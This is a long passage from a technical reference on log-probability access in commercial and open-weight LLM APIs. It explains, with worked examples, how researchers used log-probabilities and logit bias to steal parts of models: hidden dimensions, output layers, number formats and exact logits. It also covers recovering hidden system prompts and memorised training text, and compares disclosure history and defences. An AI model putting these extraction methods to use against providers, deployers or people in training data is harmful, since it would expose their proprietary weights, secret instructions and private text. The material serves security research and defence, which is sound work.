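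Counting is also more cumbersome on Anthropic's compatibility interface, which requires n, the number of responses per request, to be 1, so a researcher who needs 900 responses to a prompt would have to send it 900 times. The interface also lacks prompt caching, in which the provider reuses earlier work on the same prompt, though Anthropic's own software development kits offer it. Google Cloud has a preview feature that returns several responses to one request and charges for the prompt only once, which helps when the prompt is long.

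### xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba

In Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 count, every xAI model on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities, including Grok 4, whose weights were private. The count does not cover newer xAI models such as Grok 4.7, which Google's cloud service added in September 2026.

A cap of 8 is enough for many tests. Both "yes" and "no" will often be among the eight most likely answers to a simple question, as will the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test. A list of 8 is less useful for comparing two unlikely words, and it sets a looser upper bound on the probability of any word missing from the list than a list of 20 would.

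DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its models' weights and also serves the models through its own API. In August and September 2025, its DeepSeek-V3.1 endpoint returned log-probabilities for up to 20 alternative tokens. Among other companies hosting DeepSeek's models, Fireworks returned up to 5 for a version of DeepSeek-V3, and Crusoe returned up to 20 for DeepSeek-R1. R1 is a reasoning model, so there is no general technical obstacle to returning log-probabilities for such models, and OpenAI's refusal to do so is a product decision.

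Qwen models from Alibaba, another Chinese company, were among the open-weight families that returned log-probabilities in the count. Qwen3-Coder returned them through Hyperbolic, an American host, with a cap of 20. Alibaba's own API may have different limits.

More recent evidence on DeepSeek and Alibaba is indirect. In *Echoes within the Reasoning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe top-k log-probabilities as a practical feature of many current APIs and cite API documentation from both companies. They designed a watermark, a hidden signal that would let a developer recognise an unlicensed copy of its model behind someone else's API. Their detector uses the 40 most likely tokens, twice as many as any provider in the 2025 count returned. They leave the question of how to make it work well with shorter lists to further study.

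### The providers compared

The table combines companies' documentation, users' reports and the OpenRouter count. A dash marks a feature that the count did not test.

| Provider | Date of evidence | Alternatives per position | Models without log-probabilities | Logit bias | Scores the customer's own text | Activation endpoint for closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Up to 20 | GPT-6.2, and other reasoning models while reasoning is on | Yes, on some models | No | None known |
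| Google | Mid to late 2026 | Up to 20 | Gemini 3.x; Gemini 4 unclear | No | No | None known |
| Anthropic | Late 2026 | None | All Claude models | Ignored | No | None known |
| xAI | Late 2025 | 8 | None on OpenRouter | — | — | None known |
| DeepSeek | Late 2025 | 20 | — | — | — | Weights are public |
| Hyperbolic, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder | Late 2025 | 20 | — | — | — | Weights are public |
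| Fireworks AI | Late 2025 | 5 | — | — | — | Weights are public |
| Chutes, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius | Late 2025 | 20 | — | — | — | Weights are public |

No developer of a closed model is known to offer customers an activation endpoint. Michaelov and colleagues knew of none in March 2026, and Google's documented response format for Gemini has no field for activations.

### Why open-weight hosts have less to lose

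Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model that its developer wants to keep secret. Chauvin and colleagues cite earlier research that used them to work out a model's hidden dimension and recover its output layer. An open-weight model's public files already contain both, so a host can't keep either secret by withholding log-probabilities.

Hosts of open-weight models also have little reason to limit log-probabilities to prevent distillation. A company that wants to train its own model on an open-weight model's probabilities can run that model itself and record the probability of every token in the vocabulary, instead of collecting them 5 or 20 at a time from a paid API. The host often did not train the model, so a successful copy would do it little harm.

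A host that withholds log-probabilities could, however, lose some customers. Lu and colleagues note that people use them to force output into a fixed format, estimate a model's confidence and evaluate the model. They argue that turning them off would make a host less compatible with common tools. Open-weight hosts often compete to serve the same model, so a customer who needs log-probabilities can switch to another host.

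Hosts still have some reasons to be cautious about returning log-probabilities. Log-probabilities can reveal that a host has changed a model without telling its customers, and 34 of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected were in open-weight models. When a customer fine-tunes a model privately, the host has to protect the new weights as a closed developer would. Someone who breaks a model's licence would also prefer not to return data that could expose the copy.

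These reasons may explain some of the caps, but the extra computation and data transfer needed for longer lists could also play a part. Low caps among hosts date back to at least January 2025, when a version of Anyscale's *Output log probabilities* allowed up to 5 alternatives per generated token and excluded two Llama 2 models.

Researchers who need more can rent a server and run an open-weight model themselves. According to an answer in *Add scores output from TGI*, Text Generation Inference, a free program from Hugging Face, returns log-probabilities for generated tokens on request. It can also return them for the prompt's tokens if that option is turned on when the server is started. Researchers could then measure the probability of any sentence they chose, as they once could with GPT-3.

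## How researchers recovered a model's output layer through an API

In March 2024 two teams independently reported that a customer could use an API's log-probabilities to work out part of the model behind it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the output layers of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in total. They also measured the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had kept secret. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, also estimated this dimension and argued that customers benefit from being able to discover such details.

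Until then, model extraction had worked only on much smaller and simpler neural networks. Researchers usually started at a network's first layer and fed it arbitrary numbers, which is impossible through an API that accepts only tokens. Carlini's team started with the output layer because customers could see its results almost directly. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and one member at OpenAI.

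### Why logits reveal the hidden dimension

If x stands for the last activation after rescaling, the earlier formula for logits becomes

z = xW

The output layer W has h rows, where h is the hidden dimension, and one column for each token in the vocabulary. It normally has far more columns than rows. Meta's Llama 65B, for example, has a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000.

W is the same for every prompt, and only x changes. Each logit vector is therefore a weighted sum of the same h rows, with the numbers in x as the weights. This means all the logit vectors lie in a subspace of h dimensions, just as all the points on a flat sheet of paper lie in a two-dimensional plane within a three-dimensional room. Llama 65B, for example, produces 32,000 logits at a time, but they can vary in only 8,192 independent ways.

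A toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two shows the effect. Suppose the first row of its output layer is (1, 2, 0, 1) and the second is (1, −1, 2, 0). Three prompts produce these results:

| Prompt | Last activation | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Logit of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | (1, 2) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

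The third logit vector is twice the first minus half the second:

2 × (2, 1, 2, 1) − 0.5 × (2, 4, 0, 2) = (3, 0, 4, 1)

A customer can find this relation from the logits alone, using ordinary algebra. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two vectors, so the customer can conclude that the hidden dimension is two. If it had been three, the third vector would almost certainly not have been a combination of the first two.

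For a real model, researchers collect logit vectors for thousands of prompts, stack them into a table and apply singular value decomposition. This finds independent directions that together account for every row, and gives each direction a singular value that measures how much of the table lies in that direction. The number of singular values above zero is the number of independent directions in the table, which equals the hidden dimension if there are enough varied prompts. For the toy table, the singular values are about 6.5, 4.1 and 0.

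Computers round their numbers, so on a real model the singular values that should be zero are tiny instead. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for the sharpest drop between consecutive singular values. They tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, there was no drop because every new vector added a new direction. With more prompts, the number of large singular values stopped growing at about 2,048.

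The team tested six open-weight models and got within one of the true hidden dimension for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 small, for which the method gave 757 instead of 768. The researchers inspected the model's activations and found that they varied in only 757 directions at normal numerical precision. The other 11 were very weak and appeared only at higher precision. The method therefore measures how many dimensions a model effectively uses, which can be slightly fewer than its hidden dimension.

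An API returns log-probabilities instead of logits, but this makes little difference to the recovery. The two differ by a constant within each vector, which Finlayson and colleagues remove by subtracting the vector's average from every entry.

### From the dimension to the layer

The same calculation also recovers the output layer W, but multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix G, so the result is GW.

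In the toy model, the customer already has such a matrix. The first two logit vectors, (2, 1, 2, 1) and (2, 4, 0, 2), are each a combination of the two rows of W, so together they form a version of W with its rows mixed. Singular value decomposition produces such a matrix from all the prompts at once, which reduces the effect of rounding.

The customer can't unscramble the matrix with any number of queries, because a different model could give exactly the same answers. For example, a second model could have an output layer that consists of those two logit vectors. If its last activations for the three prompts were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −0.5), it would return the same logits as the first model. Carlini and colleagues proved that this problem also applies to transformers, because changes in the earlier layers can compensate for a change in the output layer.

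The ambiguity is still small compared with the layer. An output layer the size of GPT-2 small's contains about 38.6 million numbers, while G contains about 590,000. Carlini and colleagues also showed that they could use the rescaling step before the output layer to narrow the possibilities to a rotation or reflection of the true layer. This roughly halves the number of unknowns, but the calculation becomes so slow as models grow that they demonstrated it only on a model with 14 million parameters.

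Companies often round each stored weight to one of a small number of permitted values to save memory, and this rounding might offer another way to identify G. In principle, only one choice of G would turn the recovered matrix into a table of permitted values. Finding that G is a very hard problem in general, and the team left it to future research.

### From a short list to every logit

No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned a full set of logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for at most five tokens per position, but customers could influence which tokens were included by setting a logit bias, because OpenAI at the time applied the bias before calculating the log-probabilities.

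The three-token example from the start of this reference shows why that was enough. Tokens A, B and C have logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Suppose an API lists only the top two, A and B. If the customer adds 5 to C's logit, C moves to the top with a log-probability of −0.06, and A comes second with −3.16. C is now 3.1 above A. Subtracting the bias of 5 shows that C's logit was originally 1.9 below A's, which matches their logits of 0.1 and 2.0.

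This works because the bias changes the shared constant equally for every token, so the constant cancels when the customer subtracts one log-probability from another. The customer can repeat the procedure for the rest of the vocabulary to learn how far every logit is from A's, which is all the information a full set of log-probabilities would contain.

Each five-token list covers four new tokens and one token for comparison. For a vocabulary of 100,000, the basic method therefore takes 25,000 requests to get the full logits for one prompt, and recovering the output layer requires more prompts than the model has hidden dimensions. Finding only the number of hidden dimensions takes far fewer requests. The customer needs logits for only slightly more tokens than there are hidden dimensions, since a few thousand columns of the table normally contain as many independent directions as all 100,000.

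Carlini and colleagues showed that shortening the list would not have prevented the attack, because one log-probability per position is enough, even if the only bias the API allows is −1. Lowering a token's logit by 1 reduces its probability and raises every other token's probability by the same percentage. If the top token's probability rises by 6.7% of its previous value, the lowered token must have had a probability of 10%. In the team's tests, this version recovered logits with about 6 correct bits, compared with 23 for the five-token method.

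### Results on OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini's team permission to test five models that were available on 1 January 2024. The team found each model's hidden dimension, and OpenAI confirmed that all five numbers were exactly right.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the output layer | Typical error in the recovered layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
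| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |

The errors are root-mean-square differences between the recovered and true weights, after the team chose the G that made the two match best. On the open-weight models, a randomly initialised layer had an error of about 0.02. If a random layer would have a similar error on Ada and Babbage, that error would be about 30 to 40 times as large as the errors of their recovered layers.

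The paper's abstract gives an estimated cost of under $2,000 for recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's output layer, but this applies only to the "instruct" version. The estimate for the chat version is four times as high, probably in large part because customers also paid for about seven extra tokens in each chat request. Providers' rate limits were another obstacle, since either version would have required up to 400 million requests.

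The researchers also concluded from the log-probabilities that Ada and Babbage used LayerNorm rather than RMSNorm, the other common method of rescaling the last activation. LayerNorm first subtracts the average from the activation, which removes one of its dimensions, and then usually adds a fixed vector that hides the missing dimension. When the researchers subtracted the average logit vector from each logit vector, the fixed vector cancelled out and the number of directions fell by one.

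Carlini and colleagues withheld the hidden dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. They chose not to recover the output layers of the three newer models, to protect the weights. They also deleted the data they had collected, so when they later thought of the LayerNorm test, they could not try it on the GPT-3.5 log-probabilities.

They did publish the size of babbage-002, explaining that OpenAI had deprecated it along with Ada and Babbage, but OpenAI kept babbage-002 in service long afterwards. They also wrote that GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 were vulnerable, but there are no published measurements for either because they had permission to attack only the five models in the table.

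### The limited value of an output layer

Recovering the output layer yields only a small part of the model. In Llama 65B, the output layer contains about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. Using it to compute logits also requires the last activation, which the rest of the model produces from the prompt.

The method doesn't extend directly to earlier layers. It relies on the output layer being linear, so that logits are weighted sums of its rows. Earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, and the first of these breaks the linear relationship. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way around this.

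The hidden dimension gives a rough idea of a model's total size, because wider models usually have more parameters, but it does not reveal the number of layers. A recovered layer might help with other attacks, or show whether a company's fine-tuning service changes that layer. Carlini and colleagues did not test either idea and saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer. Their main achievement was showing that customers could extract exact parameters from a commercial language model. A competitor can try to copy the model's abilities by distillation, which does not require any of its parameters.

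### The argument that leakage helps customers

Finlayson and colleagues at the University of Southern California used the same mathematics for a different purpose, to help customers check what a provider was selling them.

Between 1 and 19 February 2024, the researchers collected nearly 6,000 full sets of probabilities from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. This was harder than in theory because OpenAI's API sometimes gave slightly different probabilities for the same request. The researchers suspected that several copies of the model were running on different hardware, so they left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every request and used the gap between them to identify which copy had replied.

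The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but the researchers' best guess for the hidden dimension was 4,096. They reasoned that faulty outputs could only increase the measured dimension, so the measurement was probably too high. They also noted that designers traditionally choose a power of two, and 4,096 is the nearest one below the measured range.

The first reason is sound, but the second is weak because a hidden dimension need not be a power of two. Babbage-002's is 1,536 and GPT-2 small's is 768. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650, and 4,096 is a plausible guess below that. Carlini's team had the exact figure for an earlier version but agreed not to publish it, so readers can't use it to check the estimate.

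Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 are about that size. This estimate is even more speculative. As they acknowledged, the total parameter count could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

Their case for accountability depends on the subspace, which they call the model's image. Two different models almost never have the same image, so it works as a signature. The researchers tested this with an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a small open-weight model. The output fit that checkpoint's image but not the images of the checkpoints just before and after it, or of other similar models.

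A customer could use the signature to investigate a change in a model's behaviour. If the logits change but the image stays the same, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the image changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. An auditor could also use the signature to catch a company selling an open-weight model whose licence forbids commercial use, even if a hidden prompt disguised the model's identity. A matching image would prove that the company was using the model, but a different image wouldn't rule it out, because the company could have changed the image by fine-tuning the model slightly.

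Knowing the image also reduces the number of requests needed for further measurements. In the toy model, a customer who has the first two logit vectors can calculate the last two logits of the third vector from its first two, 3 and 0. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this shortcut would reduce the number of requests for a full set of probabilities from 20,000 to about 800. They estimate that obtaining the image would cost between $410 and $2,724, depending on how stable the API's answers are.

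On balance, they concluded that providers did not need to change their APIs. In their view, knowing a model's hidden dimension does not help a competitor build a better one, and it gives customers a way to hold providers to account. They made the same argument about full sets of probabilities, saying that cheaper access only makes known threats more efficient.

The second point is less convincing, because the cost of collecting full outputs helps deter known threats such as copying a model's behaviour and reconstructing hidden prompts from its outputs. A method that makes collection 25 times cheaper could matter to a provider even if it creates no new kind of attack. The argument about the hidden dimension is stronger, because neither team identified any serious harm from disclosing that number alone.

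### Disclosure and the API changes of March 2024

Carlini's team gave a timeline in a blog post with the same title as its paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had the basic idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working version in November, notified the affected companies in December, and waited the 90 days that security researchers customarily allow for a fix. Google changed its API after that period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

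Finlayson's team collected its data during those 90 days, while OpenAI's API was still vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues took the second discovery as evidence that secrecy would not have protected anyone for long, because malicious users could have found the same weakness.

According to the blog post, both companies limited customers' ability to combine logit bias with log-probabilities. OpenAI still accepts requests that use both, and the bias still affects which token the model chooses, but the API now reports the log-probabilities from before the bias was applied. Anthropic had nothing to fix because it had never offered logit bias.

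Customers noticed OpenAI's change when their programs stopped working. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one user described setting a bias of 100 on certain tokens so that only those would appear in the list of log-probabilities. After 3 March, the bias still changed the model's answers but had no effect on the list. Someone replying in another thread, *Logit_bias not working as expected*, linked the change to researchers using the feature to work out model parameters. *llm api probs*, an article on how to calculate the unlisted probabilities, now carries a notice that its methods no longer apply.

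The change was a substantial loss for research. Before it, a researcher could find the probability of almost any next token by adding a bias that forced it onto the list of most likely tokens, then correcting for that bias. In the example of the camper stuffing a sweater, the researcher could have compared "leaves" and "water" directly, however unlikely both were. Now the researcher can compare them only if both are among the most likely tokens without a bias.

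At about the same time, OpenAI raised the maximum length of the `top_logprobs` list from 5 tokens to 20, as a user noted in March 2024 in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* Researchers also benefited because the reported log-probabilities now exclude the effect of any logit bias, even when the bias changes the model's output.

OpenAI kept logit bias on some of its models. As of December 2026, the example uses it gives are harmless, such as making the word "pot" less likely so that a sentence about making soup might mention a saucepan instead.

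### Other defences and their costs

The two papers considered several solutions, including OpenAI's. The solutions differ in how well they prevent extraction and in who bears the burden of the protection.

| Defence | Effect on extraction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops the methods in both papers | Customers can't ban or encourage particular words |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Stops Carlini's methods | Customers can ban words but not encourage them |
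| Prevent customers from combining logit bias with log-probabilities | Makes extraction about ten times as expensive | Researchers can't measure the probability of an unlisted token |
| Remove log-probabilities but keep logit bias | Makes extraction more expensive but not impossible | Customers lose all probability data |
| Add noise to the logits | Makes the recovered layer less accurate | The model's outputs become less useful |
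| Limit the number of biased requests per prompt | Prevents customers from learning enough logits | The provider must track requests across all accounts |
| Look for suspicious patterns of requests | Uncertain, since attackers have evaded similar systems | Little for ordinary customers if detection is accurate |
| Add false dimensions to the output layer | Makes the model look wider than it is | Almost no effect on the model's answers |
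| Redesign the output layer | Removes the pattern that extraction relies on | A less efficient model, or the expense of training a new one |

Removing logit bias is the simplest complete defence against these methods. But customers use it to keep output within a required format, block unwanted words and imitate the effects of fine-tuning. A list of banned tokens would preserve some of those uses without letting customers make rare tokens appear in the API's output.

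Noise that changes with each request protects a provider less, because a customer could send the same request many times and average the noise out. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested noise that stays the same for a given prompt. More noise made the recovered layer less accurate, but it would also make the log-probabilities less accurate for everyone else. Ordinary rounding of a model's weights does not add enough noise to prevent the attack. The team found Llama 7B's hidden dimension just as easily with 8-bit or even 4-bit weights as with 16-bit weights.

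A limit on biased requests per prompt is awkward to run, though it seems less intrusive. If the provider bases the limit on the model's true hidden dimension, the limit reveals that dimension. Attackers could also split their requests among many accounts. To prevent that, the provider would have to pool records of all its customers' requests, which creates a privacy risk.

False dimensions are an unusual option because they hide the model's true size with almost no effect on customers. The provider adds extra rows to the finished output layer and multiplies them by random numbers too small to affect the answers noticeably. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768 this way. But for an auditor, this would be worse than withholding the information, because measuring the model's size would give a believable but false result.

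The more thorough solution is to change the architecture so that logits no longer lie in a small subspace. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the output layer in two, with a nonlinear step between the halves and a middle vector longer than the vocabulary. The second half would be so large that it would make the model inefficient. Finlayson and colleagues point to existing designs that avoid the problem, but a provider would have to train a new model to use them.

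OpenAI's choice leaves more of the API intact than most of these defences, but it works by making the attack more expensive. Without useful log-probabilities, the best method that Carlini and colleagues tested required 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 before. They calculated that no method of this kind could do much better, so the obstacle should last unless customers find another source of information. Later work has looked for such sources, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that even the top 20 logits reveal details that the user did not ask about.

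Finlayson and colleagues were less confident that expense would be enough to deter attackers. Once one person has paid to obtain a model's image, anyone with a copy can recover further outputs much more cheaply. However, a published image would be useful only until the provider retrained the output layer, so frequent model updates would force attackers to keep paying for new images.

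## What capped log-probabilities and logit bias still reveal

The API changes of 2024 made it harder to recover a model's output layer. But four later papers show that log-probabilities and logit bias can still reveal the number format of a model's logits, the exact logits, hidden prompts and passages of training data.

These leaks harm different parties. Number formats and exact logits are technical details belonging to the provider, the company that runs the model. A hidden prompt usually belongs to a deployer, a business that builds a product on the provider's API and adds its own instructions. Leaked training text harms the people who wrote it or whose personal details it contains.

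| What leaks | Who is harmed most | Access required | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format of the logits | Provider | Several log-probabilities from one position (the tests used 20) | Ten OpenAI and Google models |
| Exact logits | Provider | Logit bias and the chosen token | Local models and servers |
| Hidden prompt | Deployer | Log-probabilities of thousands of tokens, over several positions | Local open-weight models |
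| Training text | People in the training data | The m most likely tokens' probabilities, and control over sampling | Local open-weight models |

Probabilities can also help an attacker tune a harmful prompt, because they show whether each change makes the model more likely to comply.

### Number formats from 20 log-probabilities

Computers store numbers with limited precision. Near 1, neighbouring values are about 0.0000001 apart in the 32-bit format FP32 and about 0.008 apart in the 16-bit format BF16. Companies rarely say which formats their models use. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) showed that a customer can work out the format of the logits from a single response.

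APIs usually return log-probabilities in FP32 whatever format the logits had, which hides the original format. But a customer who finds the constant that separates the log-probabilities at a position from their logits can add it back and see what kind of numbers the logits were. The team's blog post, *precision extraction*, gives an example that includes these three tokens:

| Token | Log-probability | Log-probability plus 3.137399435 |
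|---|---|---|
| Line break | −1.012399435 | 2.125 |
| "I" | −2.371774435 | 0.765625 |
| "You" | −3.793649435 | −0.65625 |

The log-probabilities look arbitrary, but adding the right constant turns all of them into numbers that BF16 can represent.

Finding the constant is quick because BF16 has only 65,536 possible values, and each possible value of the first logit gives one candidate for the constant. The researchers' program adds each candidate to the other log-probabilities and discards it if any result isn't a BF16 number, allowing for small rounding errors. It tests coarser formats first in the same way. The chance that 20 BF16 logits would all fit an 8-bit format by accident is about 1 in 10³⁰.

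The team sent 100 short prompts to each of ten commercial models. The logits appeared to be in FP32 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini 2.0 models, and in BF16 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three GPT-4.1 models. For each model, at least 97 of the 100 prompts indicated the same format.

The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 ones because the program returns FP32 whenever no coarser format fits. A provider that rescales BF16 logits in FP32 before applying softmax would produce that result, so the older OpenAI models might also have used BF16. The test does not show the format of the weights or of earlier computations, and the researchers could not confirm their findings independently.

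The harm to providers is small, since Zhang and colleagues think an attacker gains little from knowing the format. Customers may gain more, because they could notice if a provider switched to a cheaper, less precise format without telling them. A provider can block the test by adding random noise to the log-probabilities, or by returning only the chosen token's log-probability, as Cohere does.

### Exact logits from rounding

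Even a complete set of log-probabilities normally determines the logits only up to an unknown constant added to all of them. Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that a customer can sometimes recover the logits' actual values from an API that returns no probabilities, using only logit biases and the tokens the model chooses.

The method relies on how computers round numbers. The gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers doubles at every power of two. It is about 0.0000019 just below 32 and about 0.0000038 just above.

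In one of the paper's examples, two models each choose between tokens A and B. The first model's logits are 30 and 28, and the second's are 29.875 and 27.875. The difference is 2 in both cases, so the probabilities are identical. The customer adds 2 to A's logit and about 4.0000014 to B's. With exact arithmetic, B's logit would then be 0.0000014 higher than A's in both models.

In the first model, A's logit becomes 32 and B's should become 32.0000014. The excess is less than half a step, so the computer rounds B's logit down to 32, and A is chosen if the software picks it in ties. In the second model, A's logit becomes 31.875. The steps are smaller here, so the same excess is more than half a step, the computer rounds B's logit up, and B is chosen. The chosen token therefore distinguishes two models whose probabilities are identical.

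A customer can recover two exact logits in at most 52 requests by repeating such comparisons with different biases. The customer uses 2 requests to select the tokens, up to 23 to find the gap between their logits, 3 to determine which token wins ties, and up to 24 to find the logits' actual values.

This bound requires the server to compute identical logits every time, add each bias in a single correctly rounded FP32 operation, always choose the top token and break ties in a fixed order. The customer must also know a range that contains both logits, and the API must allow biases large enough to push them past a power of two.

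Chen and Gong tested 11 open-weight models with up to 4 billion parameters on their own computers. When they gave the program one fixed range per model, it recovered the exact values for 504 of 704 inputs, returned wrong values for 103 and gave no answer for 97. All the failures were outside the assumed range.

A more careful version tries two ranges, checks its answers and switches to other tokens if necessary. It succeeded on all 128 inputs in each of three common programs for serving models (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp), using an average of about 119 requests per input. A search on another model, with much less information about the range, took an average of 2,428.

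The researchers did not test a commercial API, where the requirement for identical logits could be a serious obstacle. In one experiment, 15 of 16 recovered pairs changed when the server processed four inputs at a time instead of one. A busy commercial server may group requests differently from moment to moment, and Finlayson's team had already noticed small inconsistencies in OpenAI's API.

Earlier methods that measure only differences between logits miss a small component of the output layer that all tokens share. An attacker who knows the actual logit values can recover it. Chen and Gong recovered the complete output layer of a model with 260,000 parameters, except for the unknown mixing of rows that also limited the 2024 attack. They needed about 14,300 token choices per input, more than 98% of which were used to measure the differences. The new technique therefore adds a little information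 to an existing attack but does not reduce the number of token choices it needs.

The proposed fix is to subtract the largest logit from every logit before adding any bias. Both pairs in the example then become 0 and −2, so adding the same bias to both gives the same result. In a controlled test of 38,968 comparisons, the original software gave different results 2,578 times for logits that differed only by a constant. The fix removed all of these differences, but subtracting the largest logit after adding the bias removed none.

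The fix would hardly affect ordinary customers. It changed none of the model's choices under 9,216 random biases, although it changed 369 of 3,168 choices that the researchers had set up to be almost tied. But it hides only the shared constant, so a customer could still use logit bias to measure the differences between logits.

### Hidden prompts from next-token probabilities

A deployer often places a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't see, before the user's message. The model's next-token probabilities contain information about these instructions.

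In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word in a Wikipedia passage with a synonym and measured how long the change affected a model's next-token probabilities. Many tokens later, the probabilities of the most likely tokens had almost returned to their original values, but those of unlikely tokens still differed, so a list of the top 20 tokens omits most of the information about the change.

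The team then trained a second model, an inverter, to reconstruct a prompt from one complete set of probabilities. It exactly recovered 27% of the test prompts given to Llama 2 7B. The team also showed how to collect the probabilities from an API that returns only text, by finding the smallest logit bias that makes each token the most likely output.

Collecting a value for every token is expensive. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost by using the fact that a model's logits lie in a small subspace, so a set of log-probabilities slightly larger than the hidden dimension contains the same information as the full set. They estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo requires about 4,600 values instead of 100,277.

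The saving made it practical to use log-probabilities from many consecutive tokens of the response. This helps because a model may mention or paraphrase part of the prompt only later in its answer. The table shows the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each of three methods recovered exactly.

| Type of prompt | Text responses only | Log-probabilities at one position | Log-probabilities at 64 positions |
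|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the inverter's training prompts | 21.1 | 23.4 | 51.1 |
| Requests for computer code | 16.9 | 8.2 | 60.5 |
| Questions from an Anthropic dataset | 1.2 | 6.6 | 13.0 |

The researchers had less success with the newer Llama 3 Instruct, recovering 33% of the first type, 22% of the second and 5% of the third. They suspect that its more extensive training in safety and following instructions makes prompts harder to recover.

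System prompts, which matter most to deployers, were much harder to recover than ordinary prompts. On a 0-to-100 measure of how many tokens the real and recovered prompts share, the method scored 89 on ordinary prompts but only 38 and 34 on two collections of system prompts. A method that used only text scored 25 and 32 on those collections, so log-probabilities helped considerably on the first but very little on the second. Training the inverter further on 50 examples from each collection raised its scores to 51 and 44.

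Nazir and colleagues ran their tests on local models, where they could read every log-probability. They argue that the method would also work on an API like OpenAI's. The customer finds the smallest bias that makes a given token the most likely, then subtracts that bias from the log-probability of the original top token to get the given token's log-probability. The reported log-probabilities don't need to include the bias, and OpenAI's haven't since March 2024.

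However, collecting 4,600 values would take about 17,000 requests for one position and about 270,000 for 16 positions, at the 3.7 requests per logit that Carlini and colleagues needed without useful log-probabilities.

The attacker would also need an inverter that suits the target model. Nazir and colleagues trained theirs on about 2 million prompts and the target model's log-probabilities. Their inverter trained on Llama 2 scored 38 for shared tokens when used against Mistral 7B, while the text-only method scored 61. A suitable inverter is easier to get when the deployer uses an open-weight model, because the attacker can download the same model and train an inverter on it cheaply.

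Removing logit bias would block this attack, but other methods recover hidden text from the model's answers alone. *PTP* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct a prompt from a single text response. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers told eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to keep a number secret while answering unrelated questions. The researchers then inferred the number from the answers, and in a more realistic test they extracted full Social Security numbers from an AI agent.

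If a model's weights are public, an attacker can compute log-probabilities locally even when the host withholds them. The attack in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) places each possible secret in the prompt and uses a local copy of the model to calculate how likely the observed answers would be. This identified the correct four-digit PIN among 10,000 candidates, even after the researchers had removed every answer that contained the PIN or a similar number.

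Deployers should therefore keep passwords and personal data out of prompts wherever possible, whatever the API returns. Recovering a prompt can also serve the public. Nazir and colleagues suggest using inversion to detect malicious prompts, and researchers could use it to learn which of a product's behaviours come from hidden instructions.

### Training text and the length of the list

Models sometimes reproduce private emails or copyrighted passages from their training data. Liu and colleagues estimate the fewest requests, on average, needed to make an API produce a protected passage. They assume that the API returns the m most likely tokens with their probabilities, and that the attacker can set the temperature and limit sampling to the k most likely tokens.

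The earlier *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) calculates the chance that a model produces a passage under fixed sampling settings. If the chance in one attempt is p, the chance of seeing the passage at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When the settings allow only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, a passage containing any token outside those 40 will never appear, however many attempts the attacker makes.

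Liu and colleagues instead assume that the attacker chooses the best settings for each token. If the correct token is the model's rth choice, the attacker limits sampling to the top r tokens and raises the temperature until all of them are about equally likely. The correct token then has a probability of about 1/r. Multiplying these probabilities across the passage gives an upper limit on the chance of producing all of it.

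Suppose a passage has 50 tokens, and the correct token is the model's first choice at 48 positions, its second choice at one and its fourth at another. The chance that one attempt produces the passage is at most 1/2 × 1/4, or one in eight, so the attacker needs at least eight attempts on average. If the correct token were the second choice at all 50 positions, the attacker would need at least about 10¹⁵ attempts on average.

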